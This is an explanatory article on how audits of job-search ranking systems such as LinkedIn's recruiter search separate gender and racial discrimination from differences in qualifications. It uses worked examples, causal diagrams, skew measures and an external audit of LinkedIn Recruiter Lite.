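# Detecting ranking bias in job-search platforms: how audits separate discrimination from differences in qualifications

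## What hiring platforms rank, and what counts as discrimination

Job-search platforms such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Monster use ranking software to decide the order in which users see job advertisements and candidates' profiles. Ranking bias is a pattern in which the software places members of one group, such as women or an ethnic minority, lower than other people for reasons unrelated to the work. An audit is a systematic attempt by the platform or outsiders to detect this pattern. The main difficulty is that a group may also rank lower because its members have, on average, less of the experience or skill the job requires, and the list looks the same in both cases.

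*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), describes how platforms rank candidates for recruiters and job openings for job seekers. A candidate ranked low in a recruiter's list loses out because nobody opens their profile. The harm to a job seeker shown a poor list of openings is less visible, because they never learn that a better job existed.

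### One recruiter search, step by step

*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) describes LinkedIn's recruiter tool as a two-stage system. It gives the example of a recruiter at a technology company in New York who wants someone nearby with Python skills and at least three years of management experience.

The first stage is retrieval. In *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn*, the company's engineers Geyik, Guo and colleagues (2018) describe a search engine that turns the request into a query combining structured fields (job title, skill, region) with free keywords, then pulls the matching profiles out of hundreds of millions. A programmer who has used Python for years but never typed the word into a profile may drop out at this point. No later stage can bring that person back, as Zhao and Wei (2026) point out in their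 review of recruitment systems, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*. An auditor who studies only the order of the list will therefore miss anyone whom retrieval left out. Auditors also compare a group's share of the top places with its share of the candidate pool. That pool can be either the retrieved profiles or the whole database, and the two can give different answers.

In the second stage, models score every retrieved profile, and the recruiter sees the profiles in descending order of score. Behzad and colleagues describe the score as a combination of LinkedIn's estimates of whether the person is qualified and whether they are willing to respond. LinkedIn has a commercial reason to include willingness, since even a well-qualified candidate is of no use to the recruiter if they ignore the message. In *Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn* (2018),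 LinkedIn's engineers state that the key business metric for the recruiter product is based on accepted messages, meaning those to which the candidate replies positively.

A small calculation shows the consequence. Suppose the score is simply the chance of an accepted message:

chance of an accepted message = chance that the recruiter writes × chance that the candidate accepts, given a message

If recruiters would message Anna with probability 0.50 and Ben with probability 0.40, but Anna accepts 20 percent of such messages and Ben 30 percent, multiplying the probabilities gives Anna a score of 0.10 and Ben 0.12. Ben then ranks first, even though recruiters prefer Anna. LinkedIn's real models are more elaborate, but any score that increases with the chance of a reply can reverse recruiters' order of preference.

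LinkedIn logs each search's results, the recruiter's clicks and messages, and the candidates' replies, and its engineers use these logs to train the next version of the ranking models. A candidate ranked near the bottom gets few clicks, and those few clicks then influence later rankings.

Systems that rank jobs for job seekers are built similarly. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves jobs, then uses a small language model to reorder the top 250 results. The model predicts how relevant each job is to the query and whether the member will click on it, apply or dismiss it. Its inputs include the member's profile and recent activity, such as the last ten job titles the member interacted with. Two equally qualified people with different clicking habits can therefore get different lists.

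### Why place in the list matters

People tend to favour items at the top of a list, partly because they see them first and partly because they trust whoever made the list. This is called position bias. Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2023), in *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, saw how it arises while working with the human resources department of a large European company. Screening officers there aimed to spend about one minute on each candidate. Some went through the whole list, but others stopped once they had enough candidates who met the minimum requirements. If an officer who stopped early had one slot and two acceptable candidates, they selected whichever came first and never read the other's application. Officers could even sort the list by last name, so a high position did not necessarily reflect a judgment of quality.

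Position bias persists even when all the candidates are visible at once. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) showed 1,079 people one-page lists of ten workers from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with everyday tasks. Each participant picked four workers in order of preference, and different participants saw the same workers in different orders. The regression implies that, at equal reviews, reliability, completed tasks and gender, a worker about three places lower had roughly half the odds of being picked first and about a fifth lower odds of being among the four. The participants were online crowd workers, and the researchers told them that the ranking algorithm had analysed full résumés they could not see. This made some deference to the ranking reasonable, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professional recruiters.

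Exposure is the attention a candidate can expect from a given place. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, illustrate it with six applicants for a software engineering job. Relevance here means the share of employers who would find the applicant suitable, and exposure at place *j* is 1/log(1 + *j*), a standard curve in research on search engines. With logarithms to base 2, the first place has an exposure of 1:

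| Place | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The women's average relevance is 4 percent lower than the men's (0.76 against 0.79), but their average exposure is 45 percent lower (0.39 against 0.71). (Singh and Joachims give the exposure gap as 30 percent, which is closer to the absolute difference of 0.32.) Sorting by score turns a trivial difference in relevance into a large difference in exposure. However, the exposure curve is a convention that nobody derived from watching recruiters. If an officer stopped after three acceptable candidates, the women in this list would get no exposure.

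### Protected attributes, proxies and qualification signals

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender, race, age or disability, for which the law restricts unequal treatment in hiring. A proxy is information that is not a protected attribute but correlates with one. First names, attendance at a women's college and career breaks are common examples, and Fabris and colleagues add the languages a person lists on a CV, which often correlate with a migration background. A qualification signal is anything in a profile that a ranking system uses as evidence of fitness for the job, whether or not it is good evidence.

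The same line in a CV can be both evidence of a qualification and a proxy for a protected trait. Spoken Polish is a qualification for a job with Polish customers, but for a warehouse job it reveals little beyond where someone's family comes from. A career break may mean that a surgeon is out of practice, but it also correlates with being a mother. Much of the disagreement about audits concerns such lines.

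"Discrimination" can refer to unequal treatment or unequal results. Unequal treatment means that a platform ranks two otherwise similar people differently because of a protected attribute. Unequal results mean that one group gets a smaller share of the top places, or less exposure, for any reason. Courts and regulators have their own tests for each. The six applicants above have unequal results, but the table doesn't establish unequal treatment. Singh and Joachims note that the small gap in relevance might exist because 3 percent of employers are biased against women. If so, a ranker that sorts correctly by relevance passes on their bias.

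A platform can also treat groups unequally and produce nearly equal results. As of 2019, LinkedIn reordered its recruiter results by gender. Behzad and colleagues explain that the software filled each place in the list with the highest-scoring candidate from whichever group was then most underrepresented. This procedure uses a protected attribute to even out the groups' shares of the results. A ranker that marks down graduates of a women's college is harder to classify, because it gives a man and a woman with identical profiles the same score, but almost everyone it marks down for that reason is a woman.

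Economists also distinguish discrimination by its motive. A recruiter who passes over good older applicants out of dislike for working with older people practises taste-based discrimination. A recruiter without that dislike may still pass over older applicants in the belief, which can be false, that they are slower on average with new software. This is statistical discrimination, in which the recruiter uses age in place of missing information about the individual. The economics paper *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* shows that many combinations of preferences and beliefs produce exactly the same treatment, so a researcher who assumes that beliefs are accurate can mistake a false belief about a group for hostility towards it.

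A predictive model has no tastes of its own, but it uses whatever features predict its target, which is close to statistical discrimination by design. If the target is what recruiters did in the past, the model can predict their behaviour quite accurately and still be wrong about who would do the job well. Its ranking then reproduces the recruiters' tastes, because those tastes shaped the behaviour it predicts.

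### How a ranker can sort by gender without receiving it

A model can learn to favour men even if the gender field is deleted. Suppose recruiters have long favoured men for engineering jobs, and a company trains a model on CVs and records of whom the recruiters contacted. The phrase "women's rowing team" appears mostly in CVs that recruiters passed over, so the model learns to give CVs with that phrase a lower score.

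Behaviour can carry the same information. *LinkedIn's job-matching AI was biased. The company's solution?* (MIT Technology Review, 2021) reported that LinkedIn's matching algorithms excluded name, age, gender and race but still referred more men than women for open roles. John Jersin, a former vice president at the company, explained that men more often apply for jobs beyond their qualifications and engage more aggressively with recruiters, while women tend to apply for jobs whose requirements they meet. An algorithm that rewards likely applications and replies turns that difference into a difference in rank. This is the same mechanism as in the example of Anna and Ben, with the reply rate correlated with gender.

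These indirect routes are not always the main ones. In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2024) submitted profiles that were identical except for gender to Chinese job boards and found modest differences in the jobs recommended. Most of the difference came from the boards matching the text of job ads to the gender applicants declared in their résumés, and recruiters' reactions contributed little.

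### What a gap leaves open

A raw gap is the difference between groups in rank or exposure before any adjustment for qualifications, so it can't establish discrimination on its own. For example, in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied a recommender at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, that uses the text of a job ad and a CV to predict how well they match. Over 27 months and 58,765 jobs, it recommended women at 0.64 times the rate of men.

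Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model may have absorbed bias from the years before September 2021, when recruiters still saw names and photos. The route is plausible: Jobindex trained the model on the replies of candidates whom recruiters had contacted, so a person whom recruiters passed over could never supply a positive example. But another figure in the same study makes this look incomplete. When recruiters skipped the recommendations and used an ordinary keyword search, with no AI ranking and with names and photos hidden, women still appeared among the CVs they viewed at only 0.69 times the men's rate. A keyword search has no past choices to absorb. (Recruiters chose which jobs to handle this way, so the two sets of jobs may differ.)

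Some of the gap may come from the mix of jobs. These figures use every available CV as the pool, whatever the occupation, so a run of ads for electricians would lower the ratio even if the ranker treated all electricians alike. The mix probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When Kaya and Bogers compared the people recruiters contacted with the CVs in the same job category, men were overrepresented among those contacted in 74 of 87 categories. That count also reflects the recruiters' own decisions, and men and women within a category may differ in seniority or experience.

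Behavioural data are also hard to interpret. Zhao and Wei observe that a missing application can mean that the person never saw the job, did not want it, expected a rejection or was unsuited to it. Auditors can rarely examine the ranking systems directly. ZipRecruiter's chief executive told MIT Technology Review that the company leaves names out of its ranking and uses 64 other types of information, including geographical data, but does not discuss the details. Behzad and colleagues had to reconstruct LinkedIn's system from publications, some of them several years old.

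Auditors use four kinds of evidence to separate discrimination from differences in qualifications. They can collect real rankings and measure how far a group's share of the top places falls below its share of the candidate pool. They can compare real candidates with similar recorded qualifications and see how much of the gap remains. They can submit invented profiles that are identical except for a signal of gender, race or age, so any difference in rank larger than chance would produce must come from that signal. If they can learn what happened to the candidates afterwards, they can also check whether people from the lower-ranked group did better than the people ranked above them.

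## Deciding which differences count as qualifications

An auditor has to decide what to measure before collecting any data. The same rankings can show a large gap between men and women, a small one or none, depending on which differences between candidates the auditor treats as qualifications. An auditor who chooses the qualifications after seeing the results can usually find a set that supports the conclusion they wanted.

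An audit can measure the raw gap, the adjusted gap or the direct effect. The raw gap makes no allowance for qualifications. The adjusted gap is the difference that remains between candidates with similar recorded qualifications, and regressions on the results of résumé search engines estimate it. The direct effect is the change in rank when gender, or a signal of it such as a first name, is changed and the rest of the profile stays the same.

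### The paths from gender to rank

A causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to something it influences, shows how the three quantities differ. In a recruiter search, one arrow runs from gender to experience, because women may have spent fewer years in an occupation. Experience affects both rank and keywords, since people who have done more work have more skills to list. Another arrow runs from gender to keywords, because men and women may describe the same career differently. Quartz reported that LinkedIn analysed over 141 million US profiles and found that women listed 11 percent fewer skills than men, but that figure does not separate differences in experience from differences in self-description. Two more arrows run from gender to reply behaviour and from reply behaviour to rank. The last arrow runs directly from gender to rank and exists only if the ranker takes a name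 or gender field as input.

Suppose, for example, that the women in a search average two fewer years of experience than the men. The ranker gives one point for each year of experience and one for each matching keyword. Profiles gain one matching keyword for every two years of experience, but women list one fewer than men with the same experience. The ranker also subtracts one point from women's scores because it predicts fewer replies from them, and another point for a feminine first name.

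| Path | Raw gap | Gap adjusted for experience | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender → experience → rank | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gender → experience → keywords → rank | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gender → keywords → rank | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gender → reply behaviour → rank | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gender → rank | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total points | 6 | 3 | 1 |

If the platform hid names from the ranker, the direct effect would fall to zero, and an audit of that effect alone would find nothing wrong even though women would still score five points lower on average.

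The subtraction works this neatly only because the example has no hidden influences. Suppose an occupation is hostile to women, and only unusually capable women stay in it for ten years. Women with ten years' experience would then be more capable on average than men with the same experience, and the adjusted gap would mix that difference in ability with the ranker's treatment of women.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus et al., 2017) calls a variable "resolving" if the analyst accepts its influence as legitimate. An auditor who accepts experience as resolving excuses both paths that run through it, including the one that continues through keywords. The paper shows that this creates a problem for a ranker without access to gender. In the example, ignoring keywords would remove the gender → keywords → rank path, but it would also remove the point that keywords carry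 from experience, which the auditor had accepted. With access to gender, the platform could keep using keywords and add one point to every woman's score, but it would then be treating candidates differently by gender.

### An example with two levels of experience

A hypothetical search returns 100 men and 100 women. The first page includes 30 percent of the candidates with long experience and 10 percent of those with short experience.

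| | Men | Men on first page | Women | Women on first page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long experience | 60 | 18 (30%) | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Short experience | 40 | 4 (10%) | 70 | 7 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 22 (22%) | 100 | 16 (16%) |

Before accounting for experience, men are 6 percentage points more likely than women to reach the first page. The impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often, is 0.73. Among candidates with the same level of experience, the gap is zero, so differences in experience account for all of the raw gap. Men are 30 points more likely to have long experience, which raises the chance of reaching the first page by 20 points, and 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06.

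An auditor has to choose between assumptions that the table can't test. An auditor who reports no gap assumes that long experience makes people so much better at the job that they deserve three times the chance, and that the audit shouldn't consider how they got that experience. An auditor who reports the 0.73 as discrimination assumes either that people with short experience would do the job just as well, or that women lack experience because of earlier discrimination that the audit should count.

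Comparing women and men at the same level also doesn't reveal the direct effect of gender. If the women at each level had better degrees than the men, the degrees could cancel out a penalty for feminine first names. Finding that penalty would require a test with profiles that are identical except for the first name.

### Two opposite errors

Leaving out a real qualification produces omitted-variable bias. If the job is rewiring hospitals and the auditor has no data on experience, the 0.73 will look like discrimination even if the extra years matter a great deal.

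The opposite error, included-variable bias, comes from adjusting for something that is related to group membership but has little to do with the job. The standard example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power required a high school diploma for transfers within the company. Black employees were less likely to have one, partly because of discrimination in schooling, and the diploma was unrelated to the ability to do the work. A statistician who compared only employees with the same schooling would have found no racial gap, because the company applied its rule to everyone.

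*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) measured both biases using 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44 percent of the white people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people. The odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for the two minority groups as for white people. Adjusting for nearly everything officers had recorded before the frisk reduced that ratio to about 1.2. But the records included items such as "furtive movements", which officers noted more often for some racial groups and which poorly predicted whether someone had a weapon.

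Their alternative, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps. First, the analyst uses all the recorded information to estimate how likely each decision is to turn out well (here, how likely a frisk is to find a weapon). Second, the analyst compares people from different groups who have the same estimate, ignoring everything else about them. Third, the analyst calculates how much an unrecorded factor could change the answer. On this comparison, Black and Hispanic pedestrians had about twice the odds of being frisked. The result held even when an unrecorded factor was assumed to triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

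The risk-adjusted figure is higher than the raw one because the white people officers stopped were more likely to be carrying a weapon (an estimated 2.7 percent, compared with 1.5 percent of Black people and 1.7 percent of Hispanic people). Omitting a relevant variable can therefore hide a disparity as well as exaggerate one.

Jung and colleagues also ran the comparison on simulated stops in which race played no part in the decision to frisk. The regression with all the controls correctly showed no difference in treatment between people with the same records. The risk-adjusted disparity was still 1.6 for Black and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians, because the simulated officers relied on information that predicted little, as Duke Power had.

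This method is hard to apply to a job platform. A frisk shows whether someone was carrying a weapon, but a platform's data mostly show who received a message and who replied. If the auditor counts a recruiter's message as the good outcome, the estimate of each candidate's qualification will reflect the recruiters' preferences. Outcomes also exist only for the people recruiters chose, so the auditor has to assume that other people with the same records would have had similar outcomes.

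### Discrimination that happened before the search

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, offer a vocabulary for the second reading of the experience example. Direct discrimination means that a decision-maker treats two people differently because of their group when everything else visible about them is the same. Total discrimination is any difference in treatment between equally qualified members of the two groups. Systemic discrimination is the part of the total that arises because earlier or parallel decisions, often discriminatory themselves, gave equally qualified people different records. On average:

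total discrimination = direct discrimination + systemic discrimination

The measure of total discrimination then depends on what "equally qualified" means, and Bohren and colleagues argue that the researcher has to choose this reference point openly. It could be, for example, the ability to do the job today or ability on entering the labour market. Total discrimination equals the direct effect if only people with the same visible profile count as equally qualified, and the raw gap if everyone does. Most adjusted gaps lie between the two.

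Comparing candidates by current ability gives a different result from comparing them by ability at graduation when discrimination has changed people's abilities. A programmer whom employers turned away for five years may now be worse at programming than a classmate who got hired. A ranker that measures current skill perfectly would place her lower. That ranking discriminates against her if the standard is ability at graduation, but not if it is current ability. If she is just as good as the classmate but has less to put on her profile, ranking her lower is unfair by either standard.

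In the experience example, the choice of reference point matters a great deal. Suppose 50 percent of the candidates with long experience would do the job well, and 40 percent of those with short experience. That makes 46 capable men and 43 capable women. A ranker that sorts by experience alone would put about 23 percent of the capable men and 17 percent of the capable women on the first page, so nearly the whole gap remains. If experience predicted performance much better, with success rates of 90 and 10 percent, the gap would narrow to about 29 percent of capable men and 26 percent of capable women.

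Risk-adjusted regression, by contrast, finds no gap in the same search if experience is the only recorded information. Everyone with the same level of experience then has the same estimated chance of doing well, so the regression compares people within each level, where the gap is zero. This shows that the ranker used the recorded information consistently, while the comparison of capable candidates shows that capable women still had a worse chance than capable men. An auditor could reasonably report either result, but should say which one it is.

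Bohren and colleagues tested how large the systemic part can be. In an experiment reported in a 2023 version of the paper, they asked hiring managers to rate résumés for entry-level jobs from 1 to 10. They based the work experience on these résumés on hiring rates from an earlier field study by the sociologist Devah Pager, in which Black applicants were less likely to get through an entry-level hiring process than equally qualified white ones. One set of résumés had distinctively white names and the experience that white applicants would have accumulated at those rates. A second set had distinctively Black names and the same experience. The third had distinctively Black names and the smaller amount of experience that Black applicants would have accumulated.

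The managers rated the first two sets about equally, and the difference was not statistically significant. They rated the third set about 20 percent of a standard deviation lower than the first, even though the researchers had told them about Pager's findings and how the difference in experience arose. A test with identical profiles would have compared only the first two sets and missed most of the disparity. However, the researchers built in the assumption that the missing experience came from discrimination, and an auditor looking at real profiles rarely knows whether it did.

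The published version of the paper uses field experiments instead. Bohren and colleagues report that employers discriminated more against inexperienced workers and that experience greatly improved workers' later prospects, so an early rejection made later ones more likely.

### Signals that auditors dispute

Of the disputed signals, years of experience have the best claim to count as a qualification, because people learn on the job. Fabris and colleagues note that employers regard prior experience as a fundamental predictor of suitability, and that it carries existing segregation between occupations into future hiring. The number of years that matters depends on the job. If an ad asks for three years of management experience, an auditor can defend adjusting for whether a candidate has three. Ranking a candidate with twelve years above one with six requires separate evidence that the extra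 six years make someone a better manager.

An audit's treatment of career breaks depends largely on how the auditor counts time. Suppose a woman graduated ten years ago and spent two of those years caring for a child. Adjusting for years worked compares her with men who have worked for eight years. Adjusting for years since graduation compares her with men who have worked for ten, so the measured gap includes any rank she loses because of the break. A ranker that counts years worked and also marks down the break penalises the same absence twice. The second penalty is justified only if skills in the occupation become outdated quickly, and an employer could check that with a test of current skills.

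A recent profile edit suggests that someone is looking for work. It is weak evidence of skill, although a profile last edited four years ago may be missing a new certificate. People with little spare time may edit less often, and if more of them are women, a ranker that favors recent edits will place women lower. It seems better to use recency to predict whether someone will reply and leave it out of adjustments for qualifications.

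Past recruiter clicks are the weakest of these signals. In LinkedIn's 2018 data, recruiters were 13 percent less likely to open a woman's profile than a man's when it appeared in a search. After opening a profile, they were about as likely to message a woman as a man, or 3 percent less likely according to figures reported by Good Morning America. Using the 3 percent figure, women whose profiles appeared as often as men's would receive about 16 percent fewer messages (0.87 × 0.97 ≈ 0.84), and most of that gap would arise before recruiters read the profiles. Some of the difference in clicks could reflect women's lower positions in the search results. That would be another reason not to adjust for clicks, because the auditor would be using the effects of past rankings to excuse the current one.

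### LinkedIn and the likelihood of applying

Platforms rank by likely behaviour partly because data on applications and replies arrives quickly and in large amounts, while data on hiring is harder to get. Geyik and colleagues explain that LinkedIn would ideally measure whether a candidate receives and accepts a job offer, but that this information may be missing or arrive late.

LinkedIn found that it had referred more men than women for open roles because it ranked candidates partly by how likely they were to apply or reply. Jersin, the former LinkedIn vice president, told MIT Technology Review that such a system might also recommend more senior jobs to one group than to another "even if they're qualified at the same level". Men also listed more skills in which they had only limited proficiency, which would make them look like a match for more jobs.

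Other LinkedIn figures suggest that the likelihood of applying is a poor measure of suitability. According to the World Economic Forum's *This is the strange paradox that stops women from applying for jobs* (2019), men and women viewed about the same number of jobs on LinkedIn in 2018. Women were 16 percent less likely to apply for a job they had viewed, but those who applied were 16 percent more likely to get it. Women were therefore hired about 0.97 times as often as men per job viewed (0.84 × 1.16). Ranking candidates by how likely they are to apply could place women well below men, even though ranking them by how likely they are to be hired would produce almost no gap. These are averages over very different jobs, so the ratio for any one occupation could be quite different.

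LinkedIn kept its original algorithm and in 2018 added a second one to correct the results. This is the reordering by gender that Behzad and colleagues describe. In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), LinkedIn's engineers reported that nearly three times as many searches then had representative results, meaning a gender mix close to that of the people who matched the search, with no statistically significant change in business metrics. If the original order had been essential for finding people who reply, the reordering should have noticeably worsened those metrics, though the test could have missed a small loss. Monster told MIT Technology Review that it also used behavioural data but did not correct the results in this way.

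LinkedIn's later fairness framework allows a different treatment of behaviour. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) presents a simplified diagram in which gender affects a model's score both directly and through industry. When a member's click probability is added as an input, the direct arrow disappears because gender now affects the score through click probability. Adding this input can make the scores more accurate for both genders, which is what LinkedIn means by equal treatment. But an auditor who accepted click probability as a qualification would then find no gap, even if no woman had moved up the list.

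If members of a group have rarely used the platform, the model also has little evidence of their success and gives even a highly qualified member a very low score. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose setting aside a small share of sessions, 5 percent in their example, to show people who might be qualified but about whom the platform has too little data. If those people do well, the model can learn from the results.

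### Whether to adjust

The main argument for adjusting for qualifications is that a platform controls its ranker but not schools, families or other employers. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues imagine a search that returns 80 men and 20 women for a job in which women make up 20 percent of the qualified people. Raising the women's share above 20 percent would require treating candidates differently by gender, so LinkedIn leaves that to other parts of the product, such as messages that tell recruiters when women are underrepresented. Adjusting also helps a platform locate a fault, because the raw gap alone doesn't show whether to change its handling of keywords, its prediction of replies or nothing at all.

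Critics can answer that adjusting for differences makes a gap too easy to explain away. Almost anything in a profile differs somewhat between men and women, so a platform that keeps adding variables will often see its gap shrink, as the disparity in police frisks did when the regression included everything on the form. The platform has also helped produce some of these variables. For example, a woman whom LinkedIn ranked low five years ago may have missed a job that would now count as experience. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues concede that their standard may only maintain the status quo in society, and call this a conscious choice.

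The case for adjusting for a licence or a tested skill seems strong, because the evidence of its relevance comes from outside the platform. The case is much weaker for clicks and predicted replies, which depend on earlier rankings and on habits that have little to do with the work. Experience falls in between, and a single figure will mislead some readers whether or not the auditor adjusts for it.

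### Writing the choice down in advance

An auditor can make convenient choices less likely by deciding which differences count as qualifications before seeing any rankings. The first step is to list every variable that the ranker is known or likely to use and draw a causal diagram, with arrows connecting gender to each variable and each variable to rank.

Next, the auditor writes down why the job requires each variable and what evidence supports this. LinkedIn reviews its models' inputs in a similar way and says it removes unjustified ones even if the model gets worse. But LinkedIn tests whether an input is relevant to the modelling task, and if the task is to predict clicks, past clicks would easily pass. An auditor needs to apply a stricter test, whether the variable is relevant to the work, and to use evidence that doesn't depend on whom recruiters chose in the past, such as a licensing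 rule or a skills test. (Employment law has its own standard of job-relatedness.) The auditor includes variables that pass in the main adjustment, leaves out those that fail, and lists separately those on which informed people disagree.

The auditor then reports the raw gap, the gap after the main adjustment, and the gap after adding the contested variables, first separately and then together. Variables such as experience and keywords overlap, so if the auditor only added them in sequence, the part of the gap they both explain would be attributed to whichever was added first. In the invented search with a raw gap of six points, the gap is three points after adjusting for experience, two after adding keywords and one after adding reply behaviour. A reader who accepts experience and keywords as qualifications but rejects reply behaviour can use the two-point gap.

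## Measuring who appears near the top of real rankings

To measure a raw gap, an auditor runs a set of searches, records who appears at each rank, labels each person's group and chooses a candidate pool for comparison. The choice of searches, labels and pool can change the size of the gap, and sometimes its direction.

### Skew and MinSkew

LinkedIn's engineers introduced a measure called skew in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*. For the first *k* places in a list:

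Skew@k = ln(group's share of the first *k* places ÷ group's target share)

The target share can come from a reference population, a legal requirement or a voluntary commitment. LinkedIn used the group's share of the people who matched the search. A skew of zero means the group has exactly its target share, and a negative skew means it has less. Because of the logarithm, half the target share and twice the target share give skews equally far from zero (−0.69 and +0.69).

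Taking the exponential turns a skew back into a proportion. For example, exp(−0.259) is about 0.77, so a group with a skew of −0.259 has 77 percent of the places it should have. If that group is women and they make up 40 percent of the pool, the first 100 places would include about 31 women instead of 40.

The same difference in headcount produces a larger skew for a smaller group. Suppose women make up 20 percent of the pool and the first 25 places include three women instead of the expected five. Women's skew is −0.51, but men's is only +0.10, because two extra men are a small addition to the expected 20.

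MinSkew@k is the lowest skew of any group. When two groups fill the whole list, one can gain share only if the other loses it, so MinSkew is always zero or negative. A search that underrepresents women gets the same score as one that underrepresents men to the same degree, so an average of MinSkew over many searches shows how uneven the lists are but not which group they favour.

### LinkedIn's re-ranking by gender

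According to Behzad and colleagues, LinkedIn reported an average MinSkew@100 of −0.259 before it re-ranked results by gender and −0.011 afterwards. This means the worse-off group went from filling 77 percent of its expected places in the top 100 to filling 99 percent.

LinkedIn's published algorithm, DetGreedy, gives the scores more influence than Behzad and colleagues' summary suggests. To fill place *k*, it calculates a minimum for each group (the target share times *k*, rounded down) and a maximum (the same number rounded up). If any groups are below their minimum, it picks the highest-scoring candidate from those groups. Otherwise, it picks the highest-scoring candidate from all the groups that haven't reached their maximum.

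In an evenly split pool where every man outscores every woman, this produces a list that alternates between men and women, starting with a man. The first 25 places go to 13 men and 12 women, which gives a MinSkew of −0.04. Rounding matters more if women make up only 15 percent of the pool. No woman has to appear before place seven, and the minimum at place 25 is three women (3.75 rounded down). Women can therefore have a skew of −0.22 at place 25 even though the software has done what LinkedIn intended. By place 100 the minimum is 15 women and the skew is zero. LinkedIn's figure of −0.011 is therefore a fair benchmark for the first 100 places but too strict for the first 25.

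### An outside audit of LinkedIn's recruiter search

Behzad and colleagues tested whether LinkedIn's results still met this standard. LinkedIn sells its full recruiter tool only to established companies, so they used Recruiter Lite, a limited version that costs $170 a month. They worked without LinkedIn's permission or knowledge.

The LinkedIn account that Behzad and colleagues used showed names only for people within three steps of the account holder in the site's network of connections, a group they estimate at about 4.5 million. Everyone else appeared as an anonymous "LinkedIn Member". They could view at most 1,000 results per search and 2,000 different candidates per day. They counted no anonymous profiles in the first 200 results for software developers but 125 in the first 200 for carpenters, so the audit provides more evidence about office work than about manual trades.

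Between December 2024 and May 2025, the auditors ran 78 different searches and collected data on about 26,000 candidates. Forty were searches for job titles such as "civil engineer", limited to the New York area, and for these the auditors recorded the first 200 results. The other 38 imitated requests from real recruiters. For these, the auditors took random job ads from LinkedIn, used an OpenAI model to turn each ad's requirements into a search, and narrowed the search until their account could display everyone it returned. Because they could see the whole pool, they could calculate women's share of it directly. They repeated many searches on five consecutive days. Their program never opened a profile, because LinkedIn uses a recruiter's clicks to adjust later results.

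In the 38 specific searches, women fell below their share of the pool mainly in the first 25 places. Behzad and colleagues interpret their charts as showing almost no gap after about place 75. In the job-title searches, which gender was underrepresented near the top depended on the occupation. It was women for software developers and construction managers, and men for interior designers and human resources managers.

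To test LinkedIn's benchmark, they averaged MinSkew over 72 searches. For comparison, the last column of this table adds the average that a random order would give in a large pool with equal numbers of men and women.

| First *k* places | Average MinSkew | Worse-off group's share of expected places | MinSkew of a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.360 | 70% | −0.19 |
| 50 | −0.278 | 76% | −0.12 |
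| 75 | −0.247 | 78% | −0.10 |
| 100 | −0.213 | 81% | −0.09 |

All four averages were significantly below −0.011.

### What the negative scores show

A random order tends to get a negative score because chance usually leaves one group short of its share. In 25 coin tosses, for example, heads and tails can't come out equal, and a split of 10 to 15 is common. MinSkew records the shortfall whichever group it affects, so the errors never cancel out. The effect is larger when one group is small. In a pool with 20 percent women, a random order gives a MinSkew@25 of about −0.26, excluding the rare lists with no women.

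A score below −0.011 is therefore evidence against strict re-balancing, but not evidence of bias against women. The score at 100 places is the most convincing because rounding hardly matters there. Mistakes in the auditors' gender labels could make a balanced list look unbalanced, but a 5 percent error rate would produce a MinSkew@100 of only about −0.04 in an evenly split list. The measured −0.213 is much closer to what LinkedIn reported before it introduced re-ranking. One weakness is that the 72 searches must include many of the job-title searches, for which the auditors saw only the first 200 results and had to estimate the make-up of the pool.

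LinkedIn may have stopped re-ranking by gender, may not do it in Recruiter Lite, or may balance the list against a different pool. Behzad and colleagues note that in its later publications LinkedIn favours remedies that don't use demographic information. They still think LinkedIn probably re-ranks in some way, because the gaps shrink further down the list. That inference seems weak, because the first *k* places contain more of the pool as *k* grows, so their make-up has to approach the pool's under any ranking. In six of the eight searches with the most complete data, the whole pool had fewer than 200 people.

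The evidence of a gap against women is that their average skew was negative while men's was positive. In the first 25 places of the specific searches, women averaged −0.144 and men +0.040. When Behzad and colleagues put candidates from all their searches in random order, the averages were −0.105 for women and −0.064 for men. Chance could explain much of women's negative score, because the logarithm in the skew measure counts a shortfall more heavily than an equal surplus, but it doesn't explain men's positive average.

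Women's share of the first 25 places was on average 4.6 percentage points below their share of the pool, compared with 2.7 points in random order. Men's share was 1.1 points below, compared with 3.1 in random order. Both groups fall short, probably because anonymous or unlabelled profiles occupy some places. Women's share was therefore about two points lower than in random order and men's about two points higher, a difference for each of about half a place on a page of 25. This estimate is rough because the random figures combine all the searches, and individual searches varied widely.

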